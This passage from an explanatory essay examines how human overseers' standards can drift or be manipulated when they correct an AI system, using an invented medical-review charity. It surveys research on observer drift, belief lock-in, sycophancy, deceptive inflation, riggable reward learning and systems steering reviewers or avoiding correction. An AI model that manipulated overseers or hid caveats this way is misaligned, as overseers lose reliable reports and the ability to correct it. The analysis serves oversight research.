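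For "well-supported", the nearest equivalent to winning is holding up in later research. If the reviewers stop asking about control groups, and the claims they now approve fail in larger trials more often than those they approved before, their standard has got worse. One failure would show little, since a claim can be well supported by the evidence of its time and still turn out false. The charity would need many retested claims, but most studies are never properly retested. Checking a summary against its study is quicker and would catch a system that leaves out caveats, but it wouldn't tell the reviewers how many patients are enough.

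"Harmful" is an even harder concept. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026), 16 participants wrote instructions for a model that moderated comments on a campus forum or a restaurant-review site. The instructions had to permit criticism but block personal attacks, slurs and serious unverified allegations. In one condition, a tool generated ambiguous comments, asked participants to explain the model's mistakes and suggested revised instructions. In the other, participants wrote the instructions and test comments by hand. Afterwards, they labelled 20 real comments from online communities, and the researchers checked whether a model following their instructions gave the same labels.

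The match was better with the tool, with an average F1 score of 0.69 compared with 0.56 without it. F1 combines the share of bad comments the model caught with the share of its flags that were correct. Participants also wrote more concrete examples into their instructions, and 12 of the 16 agreed or strongly agreed that the tool had clarified their policy decisions, compared with 6 for the plain version.

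But the labels used as the standard came from the same people after each session. If the generated comments had changed a participant's idea of a personal attack, both the instructions and the labels would reflect the change and would match just as well. Labels from before the session would have shown whether this happened, but not whether any change was for the better.

Measuring some consequences of a moderation policy, such as how many people leave the forum after being insulted, might well teach the moderators something. But they would still have to decide how much open criticism to give up to keep those people, and they could not work that out from the number of departures alone. Even people who think that the things humans care about are natural concepts tend to be less sure that human values are, given how widely values differ between cultures.

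### The reply from two-way alignment

Advocates of *two-way* or *bidirectional* alignment think this demand for an outside check is excessive. According to Lee and Kahng, these advocates hold that people and AI systems must come to understand each other and keep adjusting to one another. Rane and colleagues similarly call for mutual adjustment of concepts. On this view, overseers work out their standard by judging cases, including the system's outputs, rather than starting with a finished standard for the system to discover.

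Teachers also revise their marking schemes as they read more scripts and find mistakes they hadn't anticipated. Shankar and colleagues compare criteria drift to the law, where judges keep refining standards as new cases arrive and never fully settle them. They question whether a "ground truth" set of labels exists to be collected. If it doesn't, holding overseers to their first verdicts would preserve the views they held before they had thought much about the matter.

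This is a good argument against treating the first verdicts as beyond revision, but a much weaker defence of the later ones. A court hears two opposing sides, neither of which controls all the evidence, and a higher court can overturn its ruling. The charity's system selects the quotations and argues for its own verdicts, usually unopposed. Reviewers can still learn under those conditions, as they did with the blood-pressure studies. That case was persuasive because they could give a reason for the change that would also hold for studies the system had never seen. Where reviewers cannot give such a reason, the charity would need another way to distinguish learning from drift before adopting their new verdicts as the standard.

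## The view that agreement can arise by drift alone

On the third view, agreement can rise without any learning or deception. The reviewers only need to defer to the system a little, for whatever reason, while the charity judges progress by how often the two agree. Psychologists ran into the same problem decades ago with pairs of people.

### Observers who share a private definition

Many studies of behaviour depend on observers who watch people, often on video, and sort what they see into fixed categories. Researchers usually have two observers code the same material and report how often they match. Kazdin reviewed evidence on what can distort that figure, including complicated codes, the observers' expectations, the feedback they receive, their knowledge that someone is checking, and observer drift. *Consensual drift* is the kind that matters most for a correction loop. Hillen and colleagues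 define it in *Guidelines for reporting research using Systematic Coding of Observed human Behaviour* as coders adjusting their interpretations so that they agree better with one another.

In an invented example, two observers score 100 video clips for aggression. By the written code, 40 clips are clearly aggressive, 40 are clearly not, and 20 show playful shoving, which doesn't count. At first both observers get the clear clips right but are unsure about the shoving, and each independently marks half of those clips as aggressive. They match on about 90 clips, and each is right on about 90. Then they talk it over and decide that shoving counts. Now they match on all 100 and are right on 80. They would have reached the same agreement by deciding that shoving doesn't count, but they would have been right on all 100.

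*Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence on Observer Reliability* (1973) measured how far observers depart from a coding scheme once training ends. Taplin and Reid trained 18 undergraduates to code a videotape of three mothers and their four children. Two graduate students had already coded every segment, replaying the tape until they agreed, and their coding served as the criterion. Each observer trained until they matched it at least 70% of the time on two consecutive days. The observers then coded new segments. One group believed that nobody would check this work, another that the researchers would check a random fifth of it, and a third that checks would come only on announced days. The researchers actually compared all three groups' coding with the criterion throughout.

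The match fell by an average of 16% as soon as training ended, then stayed roughly level. The prospect of random checks made no significant difference. The third group did better on its announced days than on the days around them, so the checked work alone would have given too high a figure. Taplin and Reid also describe two earlier experiments with larger drops. In one, the drop was 25 percentage points. In the other, it was even greater, among observers with at least three months of training and experience.

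These observers worked alone, so the experiment measured lost accuracy, not consensual drift. A sudden drop followed by a plateau also looks more like relaxed effort than a gradual change in what the categories mean. However, observers trained by a professor matched the criterion less well than those trained by the two graduate students, which hints at private definitions. The graduate students had made the criterion, so their trainees may have picked up their reading of the code, although Taplin and Reid report the result as a difference in the trainers' status.

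*Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data* describes a design that gets closer to this possibility. Two assessors checked the same observers, each using their own version of a standard code. In one condition, the observers knew that one of the assessors would check them; in the other, they did not know of any check. If observers adjust their coding to match whoever is checking, they should agree more with the assessor they know about than with the one they don't. The paper's subtitle, *A Reactive Process*, means that the check changes what it is supposed to measure.

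According to *Observer reliability as a function of circumstances of assessment* on Behaviorist Book Club, a site that summarises research for behaviour analysts, Kent and colleagues (1977) varied whether observers knew about the checks, whether a superior was in the room, and whether pairs calculated their own agreement or outside pairs were used. The site concludes that people can game reliability checks. Reviewers who tally their own agreement with the charity's system are in much the same position as observers who calculate their own agreement.

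Observers can also drift in the same direction without ever meeting. Lerman, Tetreault and colleagues (2010), in *Applying Signal-Detection Theory to the Study of Observer Accuracy and Bias*, had 61 people record aggression in videos of staged interactions between teachers and children. Signal-detection theory measures an observer's ability to tell aggression from other behaviour separately from their readiness to record it when in doubt. According to Behaviorist Book Club, feedback and rewards pushed the observers towards over-counting or under-counting, and clear definitions helped only a little. If an employer gives all observers the same feedback, their readiness to record aggression is likely to shift the same way. Two observers who have never met will then make the same mistakes on doubtful cases, and comparing their records won't reveal those mistakes.

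### Rewarding agreement itself

An employer can go further and reward agreement directly. Suppose the charity pays its reviewers a bonus whenever their verdict matches a colleague's. One reviewer thinks a summary is unsupported but sees a 70% chance that the colleague will approve it. By that estimate, approving the summary has a 70% chance of earning the bonus, and rejecting it has a 30% chance. Reviewers who want the bonus need to predict each other's verdicts, and an obvious way is to use the system's verdict, which both have just read. They can therefore agree with the system without trusting it, as long as each expects the other to go along with it.

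Discarding disputed labels seems more innocent, and often is. Suppose two reviewers each misjudge 20 of 100 summaries. If their mistakes are independent, they are both wrong on about 4 summaries and disagree on about 32. Discarding those 32 leaves 68 summaries, 4 of them mislabeled, which cuts the error rate from 20% to about 6%.

But suppose they share most of their mistakes, perhaps because they are both too lenient with nutrition research. Both misjudge the same 16 summaries, and each misjudges another 4 alone. Now they disagree on only 8. Discarding these leaves 92 summaries with 16 wrong labels, an error rate of 17%. The remaining labels agree perfectly either way, because discarding disputes removes individual mistakes but keeps shared ones. It also removes many of the borderline cases where a changing standard would show first.

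AI developers use a similar filter on models. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven methods that train a language model to agree with itself. One method keeps an answer as training data only if it is consistent with the model's answer in at least one other format. Africa and Mani first trained a specific fault into each of several open models, then applied the methods and checked whether the fault had grown or shrunk. Two of the methods reduced reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored) in 80% of runs. But all seven increased sycophancy, measured here as confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, more often than they reduced it. Depending on the method, sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs.

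Their explanation is that pressure towards consistency suppresses unstable faults but can reinforce stable ones. A sceptic would expect the same of annotators, since a misunderstanding that everybody shares is very stable. The comparison is loose, however. Retraining a model on its own answers, with no filtering, accounted for much of the reduction in unstable faults, although selecting and refining answers did contribute to the growth in sycophancy. Annotators can also read the study, which these models could not do.

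### A model in which both sides move

A simple model shows what happens when overseer and system adjust to each other. It is only an illustration. Put the reviewers' standard and the system's standard on a line, with the reviewers starting at H and the system at M. In each round, the reviewers move a fraction a of the way towards the system, and the system moves a fraction c of the way towards the reviewers. If h and m are their current positions, the next ones are:

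h′ = h + a(m − h)

m′ = m + c(h − m)

Subtracting the first line from the second shows that the gap m − h shrinks by the factor 1 − a − c each round. But ch + am stays constant, because the reviewers' move adds ac(m − h) to it and the system's move subtracts the same amount. So the two meet at (cH + aM)/(a + c).

If H = 0, M = 1, a = 0.1 and c = 0.3, the gap shrinks by 40% each round, and both sides settle at 0.25. If the reviewers at first required 60 patients in a study and the system required 20, they end up agreeing on 50. The system has moved three quarters of the distance, but the reviewers have still moved the other quarter. With a = 0, the reviewers never move, and the system settles at their starting point of 0, or 60 patients.

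| a | c | Gap after five rounds | Where both settle | Patients required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.08 | 1 | 20 |

In all three cases a + c is 0.4, so the gap in any given round is the same across the cases. Someone who records only the disagreement sees the same curve for all three.

The final position depends on the ratio of a to c, not on how fast either side moves. The timing of retraining therefore matters. If reviewers use the system every day but developers retrain it twice a year, c is zero on most days, and any movement on those days comes from the reviewers. Even a small daily a could add up to a large share of the distance.

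The model leaves out a lot. A single line can represent recalibration but not redefinition. Real people wouldn't move by the same fraction every round, and experiments would have to measure how large *a* is for people who work with AI. The model also doesn't assume that the reviewers started in the right place. If 50 patients is the better requirement, drift has improved the charity's requirement, but only by luck.

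### Counting the same evidence twice

Nobody in the two-sided model looks at any evidence, but the problem can arise even when people do. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a group that keeps collecting good evidence and can still end up confidently wrong.

The model has N agents, one AI and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate a quantity μ. In each round, every agent takes a new measurement, which equals μ plus random noise. Each agent keeps two estimates. The private estimate is the average of the agent's own measurements. The aggregate estimate also includes the estimates the agent hears from others, weighted by their claimed precision and by how much the agent trusts them. The AI trusts each person to degree λ₁, and each person trusts the AI to degree λ₂. A value of 1 means accepting the claimed precision as is, and 0.1 means treating it as a tenth as large.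 The people communicate only with the AI, and every agent shares only its aggregate estimate.

The problem arises because each reviewer treats the AI as an independent source, although its estimate already includes their own. When the AI repeats a reviewer's opinion back to her, she takes it as further support and becomes more confident, and the AI then learns from her increased confidence.

The threshold comes from how the weight of a single piece of evidence changes as it goes round the loop. Passing from the AI to the people multiplies its weight by λ₂, and passing back multiplies it by λ₁. Since N − 1 people all send it back, one trip round the loop multiplies its weight by G = (N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

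If G is 0.9, the AI eventually counts its own measurement 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … times, which adds up to 10. This makes everyone overconfident, but nearly all the evidence is overcounted equally, so the aggregate estimates still approach the truth. If G is 1.1, the sum grows without limit, and evidence gains weight the longer it circulates. A measurement that entered the loop 50 trips before another ends up with about 117 times the other's weight. The first few noisy measurements then largely decide the result, and later ones hardly count, although they are just as good.

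The threshold is therefore (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations at each of three values of this product. At 0.9, the group's belief converged on the truth. At 1.0, it still tended towards the truth but with too much confidence, and at 1.1, every run settled on a false value.

With one person and one AI, N is 2 and the condition for lock-in is λ₁λ₂ > 1, which can be met only if at least one side gives the other's claims more weight than their face value. With 100 people and one AI, N is 101 and the condition is 100λ₁λ₂ > 1. Trust of 0.1 in both directions is exactly at the threshold, and trust of 0.11 exceeds it, giving 1.21. Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, since everyone can discount what they hear by a factor of almost ten and still be locked in.

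They add that a very large group doesn't automatically meet the condition, because people tend to trust each member less as a group grows. An AI might do the same. If it gives each of its 100 users a weight of 1/100, then (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ equals λ₂, and the size of the group no longer matters. So the threshold is low only if the AI treats each user as a substantial source of evidence.

The theorem as printed also uses the wrong symbol. It states that above the threshold, the estimates μ̂ have zero probability of converging on μ. But μ̂ is the paper's symbol for the private estimate, which contains only an agent's own measurements. The average of these independent measurements converges on the true value as their number grows, whatever the agent hears from others. The proof concerns the aggregate estimate, ν̂, and the theorem makes sense with that symbol instead. People in the model who hold a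 false belief therefore still have enough evidence of their own to correct it, if they consider that evidence separately from what the AI told them.

Even with the right symbol, the theorem shows only that the group will almost certainly not converge on exactly the right value. It doesn't quantify the error, which could be tiny if the early measurements happened to be good. The model also applies only when there is a true value, such as a drug's average effect. A cut-off like the number of patients required may have no true value, so the two-sided model probably fits that case better.

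### Simulated believers and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, play both 100 people with opinions on a topic and an authority whom these people consulted. The people believed the authority was an expert, but it got its opinions from them. The four topics came from a Reddit debating forum. One was whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. A larger model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 between two extremes.

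On all four topics, the opinions converged near one end of the scale, at around 0.1 or 0.9. Opinions on Ginsburg started in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost all were close to 0.9. Qiu and colleagues report similar results across eight runs with different topics and starting opinions.

It is hard to know how much of this comes from the feedback loop. The instructions told the simulated people that the authority had expertise, limited them to fewer than ten words, forbade them to say that the issue was complex and required an "unambiguous stance". Forbidding people to hedge probably makes them end up near an extreme more often. The same model also played every part, so the opinions may have moved towards its leanings. Unlike the agents in the formal model, the simulated people received no new evidence, and Qiu and colleagues call for simulations that include it.

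They looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through a third-party website over about a year. They reasoned that if a feedback loop narrows people's ideas, the concepts in users' messages should become less varied, especially after developers release a new version trained on more recent human data.

To measure diversity, they sorted over five million concepts into a tree, with specific ideas at the tips and broad groups nearer the root. They then measured the size of the smallest branch shared by two randomly chosen concepts. In a tree of 10,000 concepts, diversity is 1 if each pair's smallest shared branch is the whole tree, 0.5 if it contains 100 concepts, and 0 if all the concepts are identical. Their main analysis used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

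On this measure, diversity fell over time among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. Diversity across all concepts fell for both models, but for GPT-3.5 it rose once the researchers removed conversations that looked like automated use. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people dividing their tasks between the two models could explain part of the difference.

The results for new GPT versions fit the hypothesis better. At all three switches they could study, the trend in value-related diversity turned downwards. Two of these results held up well under other measures of diversity. The third, for the last GPT-3.5 version, was ambiguous, and one measure pointed upwards. Among the most active 1% of users, new GPT versions were associated with lower diversity in all six variants of the analysis, but the effect was statistically significant in only two.

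As people used the chatbot more, diversity tended to fall among heavy users and rise among light users. Newcomers may discover more uses for a chatbot over time, and people who find it unhelpful may leave early, which would raise the average diversity among those who stay.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why diversity dropped after new versions arrived, and that something else may have changed around the same dates. A more basic problem is that a narrower range of subjects doesn't imply a narrower range of opinions. A thousand users who all ask about abortion would score low on diversity even if they disagreed completely. The WildChat results are compatible with a loop that reinforces beliefs, but they don't measure whether users came to agree with the model or whether anyone's beliefs became less accurate.

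### What can break the loop

People who doubt that drift is a serious threat reply that overseers also learn from outside the loop, by reading new studies, checking facts and arguing with colleagues who have never used the system. Qiu and colleagues accept that fact-checking and abilities that AI systems acquire without learning from people both work against lock-in, but they leave open how strong these effects are compared with the loop's.

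In the two-sided model, any steady pull back to the original standard eventually returns both sides to it. Suppose the reviewers still move a tenth of the way towards the system each round, but also move 5% of the way back to their first standard, perhaps because they regularly reread the written guidelines. Both sides eventually return to 60 patients, but slowly. After ten rounds they differ by only about one patient, which looks like success, but both require only 51 to 53. From then on, the remaining distance to 60 halves about every 19 rounds.

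New evidence helps less in the lock-in model. People in the model take a fresh, unbiased measurement every round, but above the threshold this doesn't help them, because old opinions gain weight faster than new measurements arrive. They need lower trust, or a way to keep their own evidence separate from what they have heard.

Lowering trust works even late in the process. Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as irreversible, but in their equations it lasts only as long as trust stays high. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ falls from 1.1 to 0.5, each pass through the loop halves the weight of the old opinions, and about seven passes cancel the amplification of the previous 50. But people who are very sure of something and hear it confirmed every day may be the least likely to lower their trust in the source.

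A third reply is that the model depends on each person assuming that the AI has not learned from them. Someone who knew exactly how much of the AI's opinion came from their own could subtract that part. Qiu and colleagues think the assumption is realistic, because users tend to see language models as objective third parties, and developers tend to treat people's feedback as if the system had not influenced it.

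The charity's reviewers know the system was trained on their verdicts, so when it approves a lenient summary, they can remind themselves that it may have learned that leniency from them. But this doesn't tell them how much to discount its assessment of a particular summary. The developers have even less to go on, because they see only the recorded verdicts, all of which the reviewers gave after reading the system's assessment.

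## The view that rewarding approval gives a system reason to manipulate

In the models of drift, neither side gains anything when the reviewers change their minds. People who take the fourth view point out that a system trained on approval can benefit from such changes. Developers reward outputs that the reviewers approve, so training strengthens whatever raises approval. The system can raise approval by judging more summaries correctly or by changing the reviewers' verdicts in other ways, some of which may be easier.

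An *influence incentive* is a feature of a training objective that makes changing the overseer's judgments pay. The charity could create one without noticing.

### Three ways to win a verdict

Suppose the system has called a summary well-supported, but the underlying study had only 25 patients and the reviewer normally requires 60. The system could win approval by changing her standard. If its justifications keep describing small studies as adequate, after some months she may believe that 25 patients are enough. She would then approve the summary sincerely, even with the full study in front of her.

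Another way is to change what she sees. If the justification leaves out the number of patients, she may approve a summary that fails her own unchanged standard. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses this problem for overseers who see only part of what happened and therefore overestimate some results and underestimate others. A system can gain approval by increasing the overestimates, which the paper calls *deceptive inflation*, or by reducing the underestimates at the expense of the work itself, which it calls *overjustification*. These invented figures show both, for 100 verdicts by each of three systems.

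| System | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts that reviewers approve | Correct verdicts that reviewers reject | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports plainly | 80 | 5 | 10 | 75 |
| Leaves out caveats | 70 | 20 | 10 | 80 |
| Puts its effort into defending its verdicts | 75 | 5 | 2 | 78 |

Training on approval would favour either of the other two systems over the plain one, although both make more mistakes. The paper proves that this pattern is general. If the system that gets the most approval is not among the truly best, and the best system does not get the most approval, then the most approved system must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both compared with the best one. This is because approval equals true performance plus overestimates minus underestimates.

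The system can also fit its answer to the opinion each reviewer already holds, which is a form of sycophancy. Suppose two reviewers disagree about 20 of 100 summaries, and each checks a random half of the system's work. A system with a single standard will agree with whoever is checking on at most 90% of the summaries, on average, while one that can tell who is checking can agree on all of them. Neither reviewer has changed her mind or missed any information, but the system has no standard of its own for the disputed summaries. Using specialist reviewers does not by itself prevent this. *When a Human-in-the-Loop Amplifies the Risk of Misalignment* argues that members of research ethics committees can introduce sycophancy through their feedback.

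### A standard that the system can change

The usual mathematical model of this kind of training, the *Markov decision process*, assumes that the standard doesn't change. The world is in some state, the system takes an action, the state changes, and a fixed reward function scores the step. The system must maximise the total score. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) instead models the person's reward function as something the system can change.

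Their *dynamic reward* model adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes any preference, belief or emotion that affects how the person rates the system's actions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. An action can change the state of the world or θ, or both. A system influences the person if θ develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it influences the person, even as a side effect.

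Since the same step can now receive different ratings, developers have to choose whose rating counts. They could let the person rate each step according to their cognitive state at the time. If θ₀, θ₁ and so on are the person's successive cognitive states, the total over H steps is:

R_θ₀(step 0) + R_θ₁(step 1) + … + R_θ₍H−1₎(step H−1)

Developers of recommender systems do something close to rewarding approval when they use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks, because each click reflects what the user likes at that moment.

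Carroll and colleagues illustrate the danger with a man called Bob. At each step, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing him the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone turns him back. The original Bob rates being shown them at −100, while Bob the conspiracy theorist rates it at +100. If the original Bob rates being left alone at 0, then over three steps the AI scores −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 by showing him conspiracy theories every time, and 0 by always leaving him alone.

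Influence earns 100(H − 2) over H steps, so it loses over one step, breaks even over two and wins over three or more. The exact value of doing nothing matters little. If it were 10 per step, influence would still earn more over three steps, 100 compared with 30.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states and a permanent change from one to the other. If the best long-run average rating is higher after the change than without it, influence is optimal once the system plans far enough ahead. This is because the loss from causing the change is limited, while the benefit continues at every later step.

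Carroll and colleagues argue that these ratings don't show Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist, because that conclusion assumes the two Bobs use the same scale. They also reject the idea that the original Bob should give a more negative rating, because the other Bob could respond with a more positive one, and neither would ever have reason to stop.

In another of their examples, a person normally rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0. In the changed state, they rate inaction at 25 and influence at 20. They prefer the AI to do nothing in both states, but influence makes them rate both options higher. Over three steps, the AI does best by influencing them twice and then stopping, for a total rating of 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, compared with 15 for doing nothing throughout. The charity would have the same problem if its reviewers gave marks out of 25 and the system could make them more generous,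 because the system could gain by doing so even if they objected at every stage.

Influence can also be welcome. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone when an AI trainer nudges her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge at first but is glad of it once she has more energy. Her ratings could follow the same pattern as Bob's, so ratings alone don't distinguish welcome influence from unwelcome influence. The reviewers who learned to tell strokes from blood pressure may have been more like Diana, annoyed by the system's first rejections and later grateful for them. If the objective defined all influence as harmful, their learning would count as a failure.

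### Scoring by the original standard

Developers could instead score every step by the person's original standard. Three steps of conspiracy theories would then earn −300, because only the original Bob's ratings count, even if the AI changes what he approves of. The AI therefore does best by leaving him alone.

However, this works only if the original standard is good. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers record his standard, the same objective rewards the AI for showing him conspiracies forever. If he later lost interest on his own, the AI would still get more reward by drawing him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Recording his standard again periodically may not help, because if the AI has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he may well confirm that he likes being one.

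The charity could lock in its reviewers' leniency with nutrition research by scoring the system on their first verdicts. The system would keep approving weak nutrition studies after the reviewers had learned better, and each correction they wanted would count as an error.

Scoring by the original standard can also leave an AI with an incentive to change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. By his original standard, an AI should push him into poetry and keep him there. Once he is a poet, he rates each further step as a poet at −10. His change of mind doesn't raise the AI's score, but the AI cannot fulfil his original ambition without causing it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose ratings count and find a weakness in each.

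### Learning the standard while acting on it

In a correction loop, the system is often still learning the standard, and its actions affect what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) classifies learning processes by how much control this gives the learner. It defines a learning process as any rule that assigns probabilities to the possible reward functions given a history of actions and observations.

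Their main example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent which career to aim for, and accepts the answer as final. Success is easier in banking, so the child gets a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor".

Learning is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world, which the learner can discover but not change. For example, if the parents always agree on a career but the child doesn't know which one they favour, asking either parent reveals the same fact.

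Learning is *unriggable* if the learner cannot change the expected reward function, which is the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an independent coin toss decides whether each parent would answer "banker" or "doctor". Each answer has a 50% chance whichever parent the child asks, so the average is the same. But if the tosses come out so that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of parent determines the career. The process is therefore unriggable but not uninfluenceable.

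Learning is *riggable* if the learner can change the expected reward function. Suppose a child asks a parent which career to pursue, knowing that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". If banking is easier, the child can ask the mother and nominally "learn" that banking is right. A system that could choose between a strict and a lenient reviewer would be in much the same position.

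In symbols, let e(h) be the average reward function after a complete history h, and let P(h | π) be the probability of that history if the learner follows policy π. The process is unriggable if the sum over all histories,

Σ P(h | π) e(h),

is the same for every policy π, and remains so from any point the learner has reached. Every uninfluenceable process passes this test.

Passing the test for unriggability does not rule out manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess, with a coin toss deciding whether it plays white or black. Normally it earns a reward if its own side wins, but before the toss it can change the rule so that it earns the reward if its side loses. Whether or not it does, there is a 50% chance that the reward function favours white, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than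 winning.

Riggable learning can lead to stranger choices. Suppose that asking the mother costs one point under both reward functions.

| Whom the child asks | Score by the banker's reward function | Score by the doctor's reward function | Answer | Score the child receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is better under both reward functions. The child still chooses the worse policy of asking the mother, because her answer determines which function counts, and a reward of 9 is higher than a reward of 1.

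Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy in an unriggable process never makes this sacrifice. For riggable processes, they prove that some relabelling of the possible reward functions would produce it. So a riggable learner may make this sacrifice but doesn't always.

In a small simulation, they also found that a learner can avoid asking for guidance. A program could walk to either parent to ask which of two careers to pursue, or walk to some money or a stethoscope. Both parents would have said "doctor", but until the program asked, its learning process gave the two careers equal weight. The best policy it learned was to go straight for the money, for an expected score of 4.9, because asking would have committed it to a career worth at most 1. This policy scored −0.1 by the doctor's reward function. A system in a correction loop might similarly gain by keeping doubtful summaries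 away from the reviewers most likely to correct it.

Armstrong and colleagues think that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. This is awkward for anyone who wants overseers to keep learning, because letting overseers revise the standard as they go also gives the system a chance to influence the revisions.

### Predicting a verdict without aiming at what it is about

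This problem can remain even if the system shares its overseers' concepts, because a system can have a concept without aiming at it. A good art forger knows what makes a painting genuine and what experts tend to miss, and uses that knowledge to make better forgeries.

Suppose the charity's system knows which summaries are well-supported by the reference standard and can also predict every verdict the reviewers will give. The reviewers make mistakes on 10 summaries out of 100, so the system would match them on 90 if it reported what is well-supported and on all 100 if it reported what they will say. Training has a reason to prefer one policy over the other only on the 10 summaries where their answers differ, and there training on approval favours predicting the reviewers' mistakes.

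Here, the system's model of the concept is already perfect, so improving it cannot help. A better model of the reviewers could make the problem worse, because the system needs one to predict their mistakes.

Christiano argues that a system able to deceive people can also predict that they would object. This is probably true, but reviewers who don't notice that the system has misled them don't record an objection, so ordinary training on their verdicts doesn't measure the informed approval that his design relies on.

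Shared concepts are still useful. If the system already has a concept of "well-supported" like the reviewers', developers may be able to train it to aim at that concept, which would be harder if it had nothing similar. Reviewers may also find the system's mistakes easier to recognise. But developers need some way to reward correct verdicts that the reviewers would reject, or at least to avoid rewarding wrong ones they would approve. Even if the reviewers made no mistakes during training, a system that aimed at their approval would look the same as one that aimed at the truth. The difference might show only later, when the reviewers faced studies they could not judge.

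### Short horizons

Bob's AI needs at least three steps to benefit from changing him, but developers often train chatbots on ratings of single responses. A system whose reward depends only on the current rating gains nothing by making next month's reviewers more lenient. Developers can remove this kind of influence by keeping the horizon short, and during training a system cannot even carry out a form of influence that takes more steps than its horizon allows.

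A short horizon does little to prevent influence that is rewarded immediately. Flattery, omitted caveats and answers that fit the reviewer's opinion can all earn approval in the next review. Carroll and colleagues note that sycophancy can arise even if one views chatbot training as having a horizon of one step.

Short horizons can also encourage influence that would backfire later. Clickbait gets a click today but makes users trust a site less, so a system that plans further ahead may avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. However, a longer horizon might also make it worthwhile to encourage addiction, so there may be no length that removes every harmful incentive.

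The length of the horizon is also not always obvious. Imagine a video site that predicts how long a user's whole session will last after each possible recommendation and shows the video with the highest prediction. It chooses only one video at a time, but developers retrain the predictor on sessions that the site's earlier choices helped to shape, so the predictions come to include the effects of the site's later recommendations. Carroll and colleagues show that repeated retraining leads to the same policy as planning for the whole session under idealised conditions, including accurate predictions and an environment that doesn't change. Real systems may therefore fall well short of that policy.

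The charity could lengthen its system's horizon in the same way if it scored each justification by how many summaries the reviewer endorsed over the following month. The system would still write one justification at a time, but justifications that made reviewers more lenient would now score better.

### Frozen reward models

Another objection is that developers can fit the reward model to people's preferences once and keep it fixed while they train the system. The system may find outputs that the reward model scores too highly, but it cannot change how the reward model scores outputs. The system also gains nothing during this stage from changing the judgments of the people whose preferences were used to fit the reward model.

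The reply is that any influence on those judgments is already in the reward model. If annotators prefer flattering answers, or answers that hide a mistake, a reward model fitted to their choices will tend to score such answers highly. The system may also have helped shape the reward model, because developers often collect preferences about the system's own outputs. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrated this effect in *Alignment Tampering*, using models they had deliberately trained for the purpose. Carroll and colleagues add that when annotators judge conversations they took no part in, the incentive is to influence the annotators, not necessarily the users in those conversations.

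Freezing the reward model also means scoring by an earlier standard, which can preserve that standard's faults. Replacing the model regularly reduces this problem, but it lets the system's outputs influence the standard again between rounds. Suppose the first reward model favours confident justifications, and reviewers come to expect confidence after reading many of them. The next reward model will then favour confidence more strongly. Nothing in the first round rewarded the system for changing the reviewers, so this is drift rather than manipulation. But over many rounds, styles that make people like them more have an advantage, so the result could look much like manipulation.

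### From incentive to behaviour

A system may not learn to follow even a strong incentive. Training can strengthen only behaviour that the system produces, or behaviour similar enough to it. If Bob's AI never shows him conspiracies for three steps in a row during training, it may never learn that doing so increases its total reward. It might also stop after the first step because of the −100. Armstrong and colleagues' theory, by contrast, concerns an agent that knows all the relevant probabilities and chooses the best policy. Carroll and colleagues similarly define incentives in terms of optimal policies, but real training usually finds a policy that is less than optimal.

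The reply is that developers can infer from incentives what successful training would favour. A weak system may miss a rewarded form of influence that a stronger one finds, so the absence of manipulation today is only limited evidence about more capable systems. Manipulation can also occur without intent, as the charity's justifications without caveats illustrate.

Carroll and colleagues present their examples as proof that such failures can exist, not as estimates of how common they are. They cite sycophancy in chatbots and clickbait in recommender systems as real behaviour that fits the theory. This is fairly weak support, since chatbots might also learn to agree with people by imitating agreeable human writing. To find out how much rewarding approval contributes, researchers would have to change the reward and see whether the behaviour changes.

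## How far AI output shifts human judgment

The four views differ first on whether the overseers' standard moves enough to matter. In the two-sided model of drift, the outcome depends on how much of the gap between reviewers and system each side closes. If the reviewers hardly move, the first view is nearly right, and the charity can treat their standard as fixed. Experiments give a rough idea of how far people's judgments move, but most participants were not experts and were not overseeing anything.

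### Sad faces

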